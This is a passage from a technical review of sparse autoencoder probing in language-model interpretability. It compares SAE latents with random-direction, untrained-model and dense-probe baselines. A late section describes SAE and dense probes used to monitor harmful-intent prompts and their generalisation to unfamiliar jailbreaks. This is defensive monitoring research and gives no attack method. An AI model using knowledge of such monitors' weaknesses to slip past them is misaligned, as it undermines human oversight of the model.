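| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14,336 | 58.2 | 78.9 | 46.7 | 86.2 | 38.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9,216 | 59.2 | 80.5 | 48.3 | 86.0 | 39.7 |
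| Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | 62.7 | 79.8 | 47.1 | 86.4 | 39.8 |

The four tasks have two, two, four and six classes, so uniform guessing would average about 35%. Always giving the most common label would average roughly 39%, because the emotion classes are unequal in size; this figure is an estimate from the public dataset and does not appear in the paper. Probes on PC1 alone do no better than that. Removing PC1 from the full activation changes accuracy by less than 0.2 points, so a direction can dominate the variance and still be irrelevant to the concepts. In some models, an SAE could therefore reconstruct nearly all of the variance by reconstructing PC1 perfectly, without learning anything these probes can use.

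Selecting the latents adds 26 to 34 points over drawing them at random. Even one selected latent beats 20 random ones by 8 to 16 points. Chance is 39%, and the random latents' margin above it is only 16% to 26% of the selected latents' margin. So information about these concepts is concentrated in a small part of the dictionary. Bondielli and colleagues' replacement of part-of-speech latents also suggested this.

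The gap between selected and randomly drawn latents measures the effect of using the labels to choose latents, and it would exist even if the SAE were poor. In the idealised calculation for the Frozen Encoder, the best of 73,728 random directions also did far better than a typical one. A large gap therefore doesn't prove that training produced latents for the concepts. To test that, an experimenter would have to run the same selection on a random dictionary and compare the selected latents' scores with those from the trained SAE.

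As in the part-of-speech test, random latents are a weak baseline because many of them are inactive on a given text. These SAEs activate at most 64 latents per token, so the average latent is active on at most about 2% of tokens in a dictionary of 3,072 latents and 0.4% in one of 16,384. Random latents score about 48% with the two smallest dictionaries and 46% with the two largest, which fits this explanation, although the language models also differ.

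### One latent against one channel

In 2024, Gao and colleagues compared the best single latent with the best single entry of the residual stream, which they call a channel. They used the same one-variable probes for both and, on each task, recorded the lowest cross-entropy loss, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the labels. Always predicting 50% on a balanced task gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. For GPT-4, the lowest channel loss averaged 0.600 across tasks, and the SAEs did better. On GPT-2 Small, SAEs also beat the channels by a wide margin.

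The search over SAE latents covered more candidates than the search over channels. GPT-2 Small has 768 channels, while its SAEs had between 2,048 and 131,072 latents, so the largest search had 171 times as many chances to find a good match. OpenAI hasn't published the number of channels in GPT-4, but it is certainly far below the 16 million latents in GPT-4's largest SAE.

The calculation for the Frozen Encoder can show how much this matters. As before, s is the separation between two classes along a typical random direction. The table gives the expected accuracy on new texts of the best of n random directions, assuming the training set is large enough to identify the best one.

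| Candidates (n) | Separation along the best | s = 0.10 | s = 0.16 | s = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 3.4s | 57% | 61% | 63% |
| 2,048 | 3.6s | 57% | 61% | 64% |
| 131,072 | 4.6s | 59% | 64% | 68% |
| 16.8 million | 5.5s | 61% | 67% | 71% |

Going from 768 candidates to 131,072 adds 2 to 5 points without any learning. The same reasoning applies to SAEBench, where the best of 2,304 channels scores 0.65. If channels behave like random directions, the best of 65,000 would score about 0.68, closing nearly half of the gap to a typical trained SAE, which scores 0.72.

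### Matching the number of candidates

A fair version of the comparison would replace the channels with as many random directions as the SAE has latents.

1. Count the latents that are ever active, and draw the same number of random directions in the activation space.
2. Project every activation vector onto each direction. Gao and colleagues read their latents before TopK sets most of them to zero, so plain projections are the right match for their test. For an SAE that the probe reads after its thresholds, give each random direction a threshold that makes it fire as often as one of the latents.
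3. Choose the best direction on the training texts and score it on held-out texts, exactly as for the latents.
4. Repeat with several sets of random directions.

The projections cost about as much as running the SAE's encoder, and nothing has to be trained.

Randomly sampling latents to match the number of channels would bias the comparison against the SAE. If a concept has one good latent out of 131,072, a random sample of 768 would include it only 0.6% of the time, so the SAE would usually score poorly even if that latent isolated the concept perfectly.

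A good latent should easily beat the larger baseline. In GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, the best of 131,072 random directions has an expected cosine of about 0.17 with any given concept direction, compared with 0.12 for the best of 768. The best of 16.8 million would reach only 0.20. In the idealised model, a latent with a cosine of 0.5 would separate the classes about three times as well as the best of 131,072 random directions.

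Nalagatla and colleagues used a matched chance level in another test, which searched for the single dimension that best separates a labelled concept's tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. A score of 0.5 means no separation. They repeated the search for 100 random sets of 50 tokens. The 95th percentile of the best random scores was between 0.63 and 0.65 in the four models, while real concepts averaged 0.85 to 0.88. For 2,560 independent dimensions, a normal approximation gives a 95th percentile of 0.65, so the idealised formula works well here.

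Gao and colleagues' results contain a similar control, although they don't present it as one. An SAE's encoder starts training with random directions, so the first probe score in a training run comes from searching as many random directions as the SAE has latents. The scores improved throughout training. In the SAE with 16 million latents, features that the probes could use began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens. The number of candidates didn't change during the run, so it can't explain the improvement. This is better evidence for learned features than the comparison with channels.

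Their finding that probe scores generally improve with the number of latents is harder to interpret, because a larger SAE also has more candidates from which to pick the best. At s = 0.16, increasing a set of random directions from 2,048 to 131,072 raises the best accuracy by about 3 points. An improvement would be evidence that the larger SAE had learned more concepts only if it exceeded the improvement for random sets of the same sizes.

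## Autoencoders trained on untrained language models

The frozen baselines of Korznikov and colleagues limit what an SAE can learn from a trained language model. The opposite control trains an ordinary SAE on the activations of a language model with random weights, then runs the usual probes. A score above chance can then come from the text, the architecture, the SAE's training or the probe, but not from anything the language model has learned.

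### What an untrained model passes on

In an untrained model the token embeddings are random, but every occurrence of a token gets the same one. If a share f_v of a text's tokens are of type v, with embedding e_v, the average over the text is

x̄ = Σ f_v e_v

and a linear probe with weights w computes

w · x̄ = Σ f_v (w · e_v)

This is a weighted word count, with w · e_v as the weight for word v. A dense probe on averaged activations can therefore work as a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the frequency of each word and ignores word order. The probe can't set every weight independently, because the models in this section have about 50,000 token types and far fewer entries in each activation vector. But it only needs useful weights for the words that predict the label.

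The formula is exact before the first layer. Each layer then adds random functions of the same inputs. Attention usually starts out nearly uniform, so each token's vector also receives a randomly transformed average of the tokens before it. The architecture therefore provides some context, but the model has not learned which context matters.

A sparse probe can exploit single words too. Suppose that one latent fires only on "dental", and that this word occurs in 30% of dentists' biographies and 2% of other people's (both figures are invented). With balanced classes, a probe that answers "dentist" whenever the latent fires has an accuracy of

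0.5 + (0.30 − 0.02) / 2 = 0.64

An SAE on a trained model could contain the same latent and get the same score, and that score would not show whether the model has a concept of dentists.

Probing researchers used random encoders as baselines before this question came up for SAEs. Hewitt and Liang probed an untrained network built on ELMo's word vectors, and Li, Cotterell and Sachan, in *Probing via Prompting*, probed GPT-2 with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, cite another precedent, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by Adebayo and colleagues.

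### SAEBench's test on Pythia-1B

Karvonen and colleagues report the main probing evidence in an appendix to SAEBench. They used layer 10 of Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model whose developers also published its weights from before training (step 0). For each version, they trained a set of TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on 100 million tokens, a fifth as many as they used for their main SAEs.

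Probes on the original activations reached 94% with the trained model and 84% with the untrained one. If chance is 50%, the untrained model keeps

(84 − 50) / (94 − 50) = 34 / 44 ≈ 77%

of the trained model's advantage over guessing. Most of what a dense probe achieves on these tasks is therefore available before the language model has learned anything. This is plausible for tasks about topics, languages and professions, where a few words are often enough. The untrained model still causes 2.7 times as many errors, 16 per 100 texts instead of 6.

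The SAEs differed more clearly than the 77% figure might suggest. Karvonen and colleagues plot the scores and describe the pattern, but do not list the values.

| Test | SAEs with the higher score |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Trained model, clearly |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Trained model, clearly |
| Preserving the model's predictions | Trained model, clearly |
| Automated interpretability | Trained model, slightly |
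| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Untrained model |

The third test replaces a layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction and measures how much less this harms the model's predictions than deleting the activations would. The test is not very informative here, because an untrained model's predictions are already essentially random.

On sparse probing, the untrained model's SAEs did about as well as direct probes on residual stream values, or worse. Karvonen and colleagues presumably mean their baseline of k raw entries, since they treat the result as a failure, and matching a dense probe with a few latents would be a success. On Gemma-2-2B, every SAE they trained clearly beat that baseline. They conclude that SAEs on the untrained model can't capture meaningful abstract features, but an untrained model has no such features to capture. The result is more useful as evidence that word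 identity and a random architecture, even with a trained SAE on top, were not enough to reproduce the sparse probing scores obtained from the trained model.

### The metric that favours the untrained model

TPP tests whether different concepts depend on different latents. The experimenter trains a linear probe for each of several classes, such as accountants, architects and dentists. For each class, the experimenter finds the latents that contribute most to its probe, sets them to zero and measures the effect on all the probes.

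TPP = average accuracy lost by the class's own probe − average accuracy lost by the other probes

A high score means that removing the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy without affecting the other probes. The untrained model's SAEs scored higher, but Karvonen and colleagues advise against comparing models on this metric because probes on the untrained model start from a much lower accuracy.

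That advice is sound, but a lower starting accuracy doesn't explain why the untrained model scored higher. If the TPP probes resemble the dense ones above, the untrained model's probes start at 84% and can lose 34 points before reaching chance, while the trained model's start at 94% and can lose 44, so the trained model could score higher. The untrained model's evidence for "dentist" may consist of a few words, in which case removing the latents for those words would remove most of it. A trained model may represent dentistry in many overlapping ways, so that other latents make up for the loss. Less confident probes are also easier to push across their thresholds. These explanations are untested.

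The result probably deserves little weight in either direction, because Chanin audited SAEBench's metrics and found both TPP and SCR too unreliable for evaluating SAEs. SCR measures whether removing the latents for a misleading cue, such as gender, improves a biased probe for profession. Excluding both metrics removes one result in favour of each model.

### Three corrections for unequal information

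The trained model's SAEs do better on sparse probing than the untrained model's because their input contains more readable information. Let T be the percent accuracy of a sparse probe on the trained model's SAE, and U that of one on the untrained model's SAE. There are at least three ways to compare T and U.

1. The raw difference is T − U. The trained model wins if T is greater than U.
2. The shortfall from each model's dense probe is 94 − T for the trained model and 84 − U for the untrained one. The trained model wins if its shortfall is smaller, which requires T to exceed U by more than 10 points.
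3. The share of each dense probe's above-chance accuracy is (T − 50) / 44 for the trained model and (U − 50) / 34 for the untrained one. The trained model wins if its share is larger.

The table shows the accuracy that T has to exceed under each rule.

| Untrained model's score (U) | Raw difference | Shortfall from dense probe | Share of dense probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 55 | 65 | 56.5 |
| 60 | 60 | 70 | 62.9 |
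| 65 | 65 | 75 | 69.4 |
| 70 | 70 | 80 | 75.9 |
| 75 | 75 | 85 | 82.4 |
| 80 | 80 | 90 | 88.8 |

The choice of rule can change which model comes out ahead. For example, suppose two scores from Gemma-2-2B stand in for U and T, with 65% for the best raw entry as U and 72% for one latent of a typical SAE as T. The trained model is then ahead by 7 points on the raw difference and by 50% to 44% on the share, but it is behind on the shortfall, which is 22 points for the trained model and 19 for the untrained one. With five latents, a typical SAE on Gemma-2-2B scores about 85%. The trained model would then be ahead under all three rules unless the untrained model's SAE reached 75%.

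The shortfall is a poor correction because it favors SAEs trained on weaker language models. If both SAEs were useless and scored 50%, the untrained model's SAE would be 34 points below its dense probe and the trained model's would be 44 points below, so the untrained model's SAE would look 10 points better. The share avoids this by giving 0% to any useless SAE and 100% to any SAE that matches its own dense probe. This makes it the best of the three measures for judging how well an SAE concentrates the available information into a few latents. The raw difference instead measures how much the language model's training adds to the final score.

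Even the share depends on whether performance is measured as accuracy or as separation. Raising accuracy from 84% to 94% takes a larger improvement in the underlying signal than raising it from 50% to 60%. Under the formula used earlier for the Frozen Encoder, in which accuracy is Φ(separation / 2), the untrained model's dense probe has 64% of the trained model's separation, compared with 77% of its above-chance accuracy. In the example with one latent, the two SAEs would capture nearly equal shares of their dense probes' separation, 37% for the trained model and 39% for the untrained model.

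There is therefore good evidence for the trained model's raw advantage. It is less clear that SAEs concentrate a trained model's information better than an untrained model's, at least with one latent. Settling this would require both models' sparse and dense scores for each task.

### Similar interpretability scores without training

Heap and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, using different metrics. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, at every layer of the smallest models and every fourth layer of the largest. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the activation vector had entries, with 32 latents active on each token, and was trained on 100 million tokens. They compared five versions of each model.

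| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Random, from before training | Random, from before training |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones |
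| Gaussian control | A new random vector at every occurrence of a token | Trained |

The main metric was automated interpretability. Llama 3.1 70B read texts on which a latent fired and wrote a description of the latent. It was then given texts with certain tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens activated the latent. The score is an AUC over 100 randomly chosen latents per SAE, where 0.5 is chance.

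For Pythia-6.9B, the results for the trained and randomised versions largely overlap, while the Gaussian control is close to chance. The overlap is weaker in small models. In Pythia-70M, the randomised versions score noticeably lower than the trained one. Reconstruction metrics are also broadly similar for trained and randomised models, and training some of the SAEs on a billion tokens did not change the pattern.

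The Gaussian control keeps the learned weights but removes word identity, since "dog" gets a different vector each time it occurs. Interpretability scores drop sharply under this control but stay high for the randomised models, which keep word identity without the learning. A consistent vector for each word therefore seems to be enough to produce many latents that are easy to describe.

The Gaussian control would be of little use for probing. Its activations contain no information about which words are in a text, so held-out accuracy should be at chance on almost any task. Higher accuracy would suggest that the experiment has an error or that the probe is using a clue such as text length.

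The title of Heap and colleagues' paper is about automated interpretability. They trained no probes for labelled concepts, so their results can't show that sparse probing also fails to distinguish trained from untrained models. SAEBench's appendix suggests that sparse probing does distinguish them. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models.

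Heap and colleagues found that, on several metrics, the re-randomised models resembled the trained model more closely than step 0 did. They suggest that this is because training changes the scale of the weights, and re-randomising preserves the new scale. SAEBench used only step 0, so part of the gap it found between the trained model and step 0 could come from the scale of the weights rather than what they encode. Repeating the probing test with re-randomised weights would check this.

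### Why an SAE works on random weights

Heap and colleagues offer two possible reasons why SAEs do so well on untrained models. The first is that text is already sparse, and random layers preserve this. Suppose that an input vector x combines a few active features z through a matrix D, plus some noise ε:

x = Dz + ε

Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The features z are unchanged and just as sparse, and only their directions differ. An SAE that could find them in x may therefore also find them in Wx. In language, z could simply record which word is present.

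The second possibility is that random networks create sparse structure themselves. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network and trained SAEs on the output. The output was almost as easy to reconstruct from a few latents when the input was unstructured Gaussian noise as when the input was sparse. Heap and colleagues don't decide which explanation matters more for language models.

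SAEs with similar scores may have different latents. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared SAEs trained on the original Pythia-70M and on a randomised copy, and found that their feature spaces had little similarity compared with those of different models. However, interpretability scores also separate the two versions of Pythia-70M fairly well, so the same comparison would be more informative on Pythia-6.9B, where those scores overlap.

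### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates trained from random models. For each latent, they took the texts on which it fires most strongly and calculated the share p_v of its total activation that falls on each token type v. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σ p_v log p_v

A latent that fires on only one token type has zero entropy. The more evenly a latent's activation is spread over different tokens, the higher its entropy.

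In the trained models, average entropy rises from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models, it is generally lower and doesn't rise in the same way. For example, a latent from layer 12 of the step-0 Pythia-6.9B fires on the word "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, medical training equipment or running shoes.

The distinctive latents in trained models combine high entropy with a high interpretability score. High entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction, because the latents of the Gaussian control also have high entropy but show no intelligible pattern. One latent from layer 16 of the trained Pythia-6.9B, which fires on many different numbers, often in street addresses, has an entropy of 0.414 and an interpretability score of 0.957. A layer-4 latent for the word "black" has an entropy of 0.096 and a score of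 0.993, and one of the control's latents has an entropy of 0.556 and a score of 0.503. In the randomised models, latents that fire on a wider variety of tokens tend to be harder to describe.

Token entropy could be added to sparse probing with little extra computation. If the latent that a probe selects for "dentist" has an entropy near zero, an untrained model might have yielded an equally good latent. But entropy can't detect every kind of learning. A latent that fired on "trainers" only when the word meant shoes would also have an entropy of zero, even though it would have to use context. Heap and colleagues describe entropy as an indirect and preliminary measure of abstractness.

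### Chess and one-layer models

Two other comparisons clearly favour trained models. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (2024), another team led by Karvonen trained SAEs on transformers that process board games. Heap and colleagues report that the SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from chess games when the transformer was trained than when its weights were random.

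Heap and colleagues attribute the contrast to sparsity. In language, many meaningful concepts correspond to rare words, so an SAE can find them in the input. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, isn't necessarily rare and doesn't correspond to a single symbol. The order of moves probably matters too. A list of moves shows that a knight went to a certain square, but whether it is still there ten moves later depends on the moves in between. An untrained model preserves the moves without computing the position. A dense probe on the untrained chess model would help distinguish these explanations. If it could read the position accurately, the information would be present and the SAE would have failed to isolate it.

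The other comparison, on language, comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), in which Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that automated interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. According to a passage from their write-up, quoted in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, many of the random model's latents fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of a recognisable context, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find a sensible interpretation for these.

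This agrees with the low token entropy in Heap and colleagues' randomised models, although the interpretability scores conflict. A random model's average score will be high if most of its latents respond to single tokens and low if many respond to arbitrary fragments. This mix may change with model size, since Heap and colleagues also found a clear gap in their smallest models. Their SAEs grew with the models, from about 33,000 latents for Pythia-70M to 262,000 for Pythia-6.9B, which left more room for single-token latents. But their metrics were stable when they varied the number of latents on Pythia-160M from about 12,000 to 98,000, so dictionary size may not be the reason.

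By the same reasoning, the untrained baseline for probing should vary by task. It should be high for identifying French, because common words are enough to identify it, and low for judging whether one sentence follows from another, because two texts with the same words can have different labels. SAE-Probes includes tasks of the second kind and reads only the last token, where an untrained model retains only a faint, scrambled average of earlier words. Its untrained baseline should therefore be lower than SAEBench's 84%, and a high score on those tasks would be better evidence that the language model had learned something.

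## Comparisons with probes on the original activations

A dense probe and an SAE probe on the same model start from the same activations. The SAE can't add information to them, so its probe can do better only if the latents make a concept easier to learn from the available labelled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on all 113 SAE-Probes tasks. They expected SAEs to help most where dense probes struggle, such as with few examples or unreliable labels, but found no consistent advantage.

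### Adding SAE probes to the toolkit

The main experiments use the last token's activations at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Kantamneni and colleagues trained five kinds of dense probe, trying ten settings for each:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the leading principal components
- k-nearest neighbours, which labels a text by its most similar training texts
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
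- an MLP.

They compared these with six SAE probes. Each was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents with the largest difference in class means, taken from a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents.

To compare the two groups, they imitated someone who has to pick a method before seeing the test results.

1. Train the dense probes and choose the one with the highest AUC on validation data, which is separate from the test data.
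2. Record that probe's AUC on the test data.
3. Add the six SAE probes to the candidates and choose again by validation AUC.
4. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

An SAE probe that does better on a few tasks is useful only if those tasks can be identified from validation data. Choosing probes by test AUC would hide this problem, because the best of eleven test scores is never lower than the best of the first five.

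With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the selection rule chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test AUC fell slightly. AUC did not change on the other 99 tasks, so the average change on the 14 was about eight times the published average change. Adding candidate probes can lower test AUC because some will score well on the validation data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that dense probes also did better in a direct comparison of the best probe of each kind.

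One of the paper's tables gives separate scores for 46 tasks. On 21 of them, a dense probe on the last token already has an AUC of at least 0.99, which leaves little room for improvement, so a tie on those tasks is weak evidence about either method.

The results on Llama-3.1-8B were similar, although a few tasks favoured the SAE more strongly than any had on Gemma. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) also found that probes on SAE latents and on the original activations tied, both averaging 92.21 across eight text datasets. A third method in that study beat both. Like an SAE, it describes each activation vector with a few dictionary directions, but it finds them by solving an optimisation problem for each input instead of using a trained encoder. The SAE's encoder may therefore lose information that a better sparse description could keep for the probe.

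### Scarce data, unequal classes and flipped labels

Kantamneni and colleagues then made the training conditions harder in four ways.

| Condition | Range | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Selection by validation AUC |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive | Selection by validation AUC |
| Flipped labels | 0% to 50% of training labels | Logistic regression against one SAE probe (16,000 latents, k = 128) |
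| Covariate shift | 8 tasks with altered test texts | Logistic regression against one SAE probe (131,000 latents) |

Adding SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any training size or class ratio. Logistic regression did better on average than SAE probes with flipped labels and covariate shift. The researchers did not use the selection rule for these two conditions because the validation data either contained flipped labels or came from a different kind of text than the test data, which would have made it misleading.

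The result for scarce data depends less on the selection rule than it appears to. With very few examples, many methods have a perfect validation AUC, and the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE. The rule therefore mostly chose SAE probes at the smallest sizes, which made the comparison close to a direct one between SAE and dense probes. Any advantage of SAE probes with few examples should have been visible in this comparison.

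Flipped labels need more care. If an experimenter flips a share p of the training labels, the difference between a latent's two class means shrinks on average to

(1 − 2p) × the original difference

When 40% of the training labels are flipped, a fifth of the difference between the classes remains. When 50% are flipped, the training labels are random and no difference remains. The test labels are still the real ones, so every probe should have an expected AUC of 0.5, whatever its capacity. This is not a control task in Hewitt and Liang's sense, because memorising the random labels doesn't improve a probe's test score.

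At 50%, the labels are random, so neither method can be better than the other, and each should win on about half of the tasks. The margins can still be large. If the texts in a task differ mainly in the concept, a probe fitted to random labels may separate them by that concept by chance, scoring near 1 if it gets the direction right and near 0 if it gets it backwards.

When slightly fewer than 50% of the labels are flipped, a large dictionary can become a disadvantage because it has more noise latents that could rank above an informative one. The table shows how many typically would in an idealised calculation, which is not a published result. The calculation assumes 1,024 balanced training examples, 40% of labels flipped, and one informative latent, with all the others being independent noise on the same scale.

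| AUC of the informative latent on clean labels | Dictionary of 16,384 | Dictionary of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | about 65 | about 4,000 |
| 0.999 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |

A probe that keeps 128 latents would usually include the weaker latent if it came from the small dictionary, but not the large one. A nearly perfect latent, such as one for a fixed phrase, would still rank first in either dictionary. The hope that a sparse probe is hard to mislead is therefore reasonable only when the dictionary has a very good latent for the concept.

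Kantamneni and colleagues also studied naturally occurring label errors. They used three large language models to label 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a public dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and took the majority label as the corrected label. It differed from the original label for 25% of the sentences. On those sentences, a single latent that fires on ungrammatical text did better than a probe on 128 latents, which did considerably better than logistic regression.

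All three had about the same accuracy over the whole test set, so this result does not clearly show that the SAE is better. The latent must have lost on the correctly labelled sentences what it gained on the mislabelled ones. With only two possible labels, a classifier is right about a mislabelled sentence whenever it disagrees with the original label. Random guessing would be right about half of these sentences, and a classifier that had learned the original labels perfectly would be right about none.

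### Texts unlike the training data

To test covariate shift, the researchers trained probes on ordinary data and tested them on altered texts. For example, they translated the texts for three tasks into other languages, and for other tasks they changed the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often performed worse than logistic regression.

One latent that detects the phrase "living room" illustrates the reason, with an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. They also removed latents whose descriptions seemed irrelevant to the task. This raised AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks and failed on a third, so irrelevant latents explain only a small part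 of the drop.

The latent detects the concept of a living room poorly but may detect the English phrase very well. English training examples can't distinguish the two. A one-latent probe is limited to the boundary the SAE learned, whereas a dense probe can combine many directions, some of which may be shared between languages.

A dense baseline also can't reveal a shortcut that both probes use. Kantamneni and colleagues found one latent with an AUC of about 0.99 on all three of their news-topic tasks and attributed this to text length. Dense probes score 1.000 on the two of these tasks in the table of 46. If length separates the classes, both probes could score high without detecting the topic.

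### How the claim changed

A few months before the paper, the same team published a forum post that was more favourable to SAE probes. It reported that they had an advantage when examples were scarce and when labels were corrupted. Several things changed between the post and the paper.

| | Forum post | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Over 60 | 113 |
| SAE probes | One SAE with 1 million latents, 100 kept | Three SAEs, 16 or 128 latents kept |
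| Choice of dense probe, scarce data | Highest test AUC | Highest validation AUC |
| Main measure | Share of tasks on which the SAE probe wins | Change in average test AUC when SAE probes are available |
| SAE for flipped labels | 1 million latents | 16,000 latents |

For scarce data, the dense baselines were no stronger in the paper than in the post. The post had already picked the best of them by test AUC, which favours the dense side. Its SAE probe still won in 27% of the combinations of task and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. The post counted this as an advantage because a practitioner could use the SAE on the tasks where it wins. The paper tested whether validation data could identify those tasks and found no average gain. The selection rule and the measure therefore explain most of the change between the post and the paper.

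The change for flipped labels is harder to explain. In the post, the SAE probe beat logistic regression on about 40% of tasks with 30% of labels flipped, and on over 60% of tasks, by larger margins, when more were flipped. But with 50% of labels flipped, two equally good methods would each win about half the time, and by wide margins, so the SAE probe's best results came from the least informative noise levels. The team later said that on very noisy data they couldn't reliably tell from validation AUC which method would do better.

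However, the paper's own experiment on flipped labels compares logistic regression directly with one SAE probe, without the selection rule, and uses more tasks and a different SAE. The SAE probe still had the higher test AUC in many individual cases. Nobody has published a comparison that changes these factors one at a time, so no single cause has been established for the reversal on flipped labels. But the post's clearest wins were on tasks about fixed phrases, as the calculation above would predict.

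### Pooling over tokens

A similar reversal occurred with probes that read a whole text instead of its last token. In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported early results from Anthropic on detecting harmful questions about biological weapons in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They took each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt (max-pooling) and trained a logistic regression on these values. They did the same with the raw entries of the activation vector.

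On synthetic prompts similar to the training data, the SAE classifier did about as well as the classifier on raw activations, or slightly better. Its lead was larger on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, with an AUC of 0.96 compared to 0.90. On prompts written by people, max-pooling did worse than using the last token. The SAEs also had the advantage of training on extra biology text.

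Max-pooling suits latents better than raw entries. A latent is zero on most tokens, so its maximum records the strongest appearance of whatever it responds to. A raw entry mixes many features, and its maximum could come from any of them. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built a stronger dense baseline with attention pooling. If x_t is the activation vector of token t, the probe computes

score = Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), where a_t = exp(x_t · q) / Σ_s exp(x_s · q)

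The vector q determines each token's weight, and v determines what the probe reads from that token. The probe learns both from the labels. Four tasks show how much this can matter.

| Task (AUC) | Dense, last token | Best SAE probe | Dense, attention pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Place is in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Tweet expresses happiness | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
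| One sentence neither follows from nor contradicts another | 0.856 | 0.807 | 0.844 |

The SAE column shows the best of six probes by test AUC, which biases the comparison in the SAE's favor. On the first three tasks, the SAE clearly beats the last-token probe, but the attention probe beats or nearly matches the SAE. On the fourth, the last-token probe does best.

Last-token SAE probes outperformed last-token dense probes on 2.2% of tasks. Max-pooled SAE probes won on 19.6%, but this fell to 8.7% when the dense side also had attention pooling and the method was chosen using validation data. The paper describes its sample as 60 tasks, but its results table lists 46, and the percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The drop from nine wins to four supports the view that the baseline matters, but the exact rates are uncertain.

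*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns against explaining every positive study this way, because the studies also differ in their classifiers, latents and baselines. In one positive study, Gallifant and colleagues converted each latent to 0 or 1 before fitting the probe. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on their own tasks, it made SAE probes worse.

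### Results from monitoring

Two AI companies have studied SAE probes for monitoring what a model is doing, and made different recommendations. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results in 2025 on detecting harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on new datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are phrasings meant to get around a model's safety training. They expected a sparse probe to generalise better because it would ignore incidental patterns.

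A dense linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on validation data and about 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt, so probes on SAE latents could at best have matched it. The best single latent could not fit the training data well. Probes on about 5 to 20 latents did nearly as well as the dense probe on familiar prompts but worse on new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

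Smith and colleagues also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstructions. This probe isn't limited to a few latents, so it tests the effect of what the SAE discards. The loss in AUC was below 0.003 on familiar prompts. On new prompts, it was 0.048 for the original SAE and 0.039 after the SAE was trained on chat data. These results contributed to the team's decision to give SAE research a lower priority.

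*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), a study from OpenAI, is more favourable to SAE probes. It used activations from a version of ChatGPT-4o and an SAE with about 512,000 latents. The tasks were to detect harassment, violence and false answers to factual questions, and to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Max-pooled SAE probes with 1,000 latents generally beat dense probes on the last token. Max-pooling the raw activations did not help the dense probes. For harassment, even SAE probes with 10 latents were competitive when there was plenty of training data.

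Sentiment was an exception, where max-pooled SAE probes did worse than last-token probes when there were few examples, perhaps because the last token already contained most of the information about sentiment. SAE probes also generalised worse than dense ones in two of four tests on new kinds of text. Tillman and Mossing recommend SAE probes when there is no compute for extra model runs. When there is, they prefer to ask the model about the passage and use a dense probe on the activations that follow.

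They also found an advantage for the SAE, but did not test whether it would hold against an attention-pooled dense probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, did train both attention probes and SAE probes, with as few as one positive example and up to 1,750 negative ones. Their main result is that extra negative examples help. Their averages combine several kinds of probe, so they don't show which kind needs the fewest examples.

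Most of these studies choose latents by the unscaled difference in class means, which favours latents with large activations. Tyagi and Heimersheim, summarising earlier work, note that adjusting for each latent's scale improves probes with fewer than 32 latents but makes little difference beyond that. The 16-latent probes in the 113-task comparison may therefore have been weaker than they needed to be.

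### Locating a concept instead of predicting it

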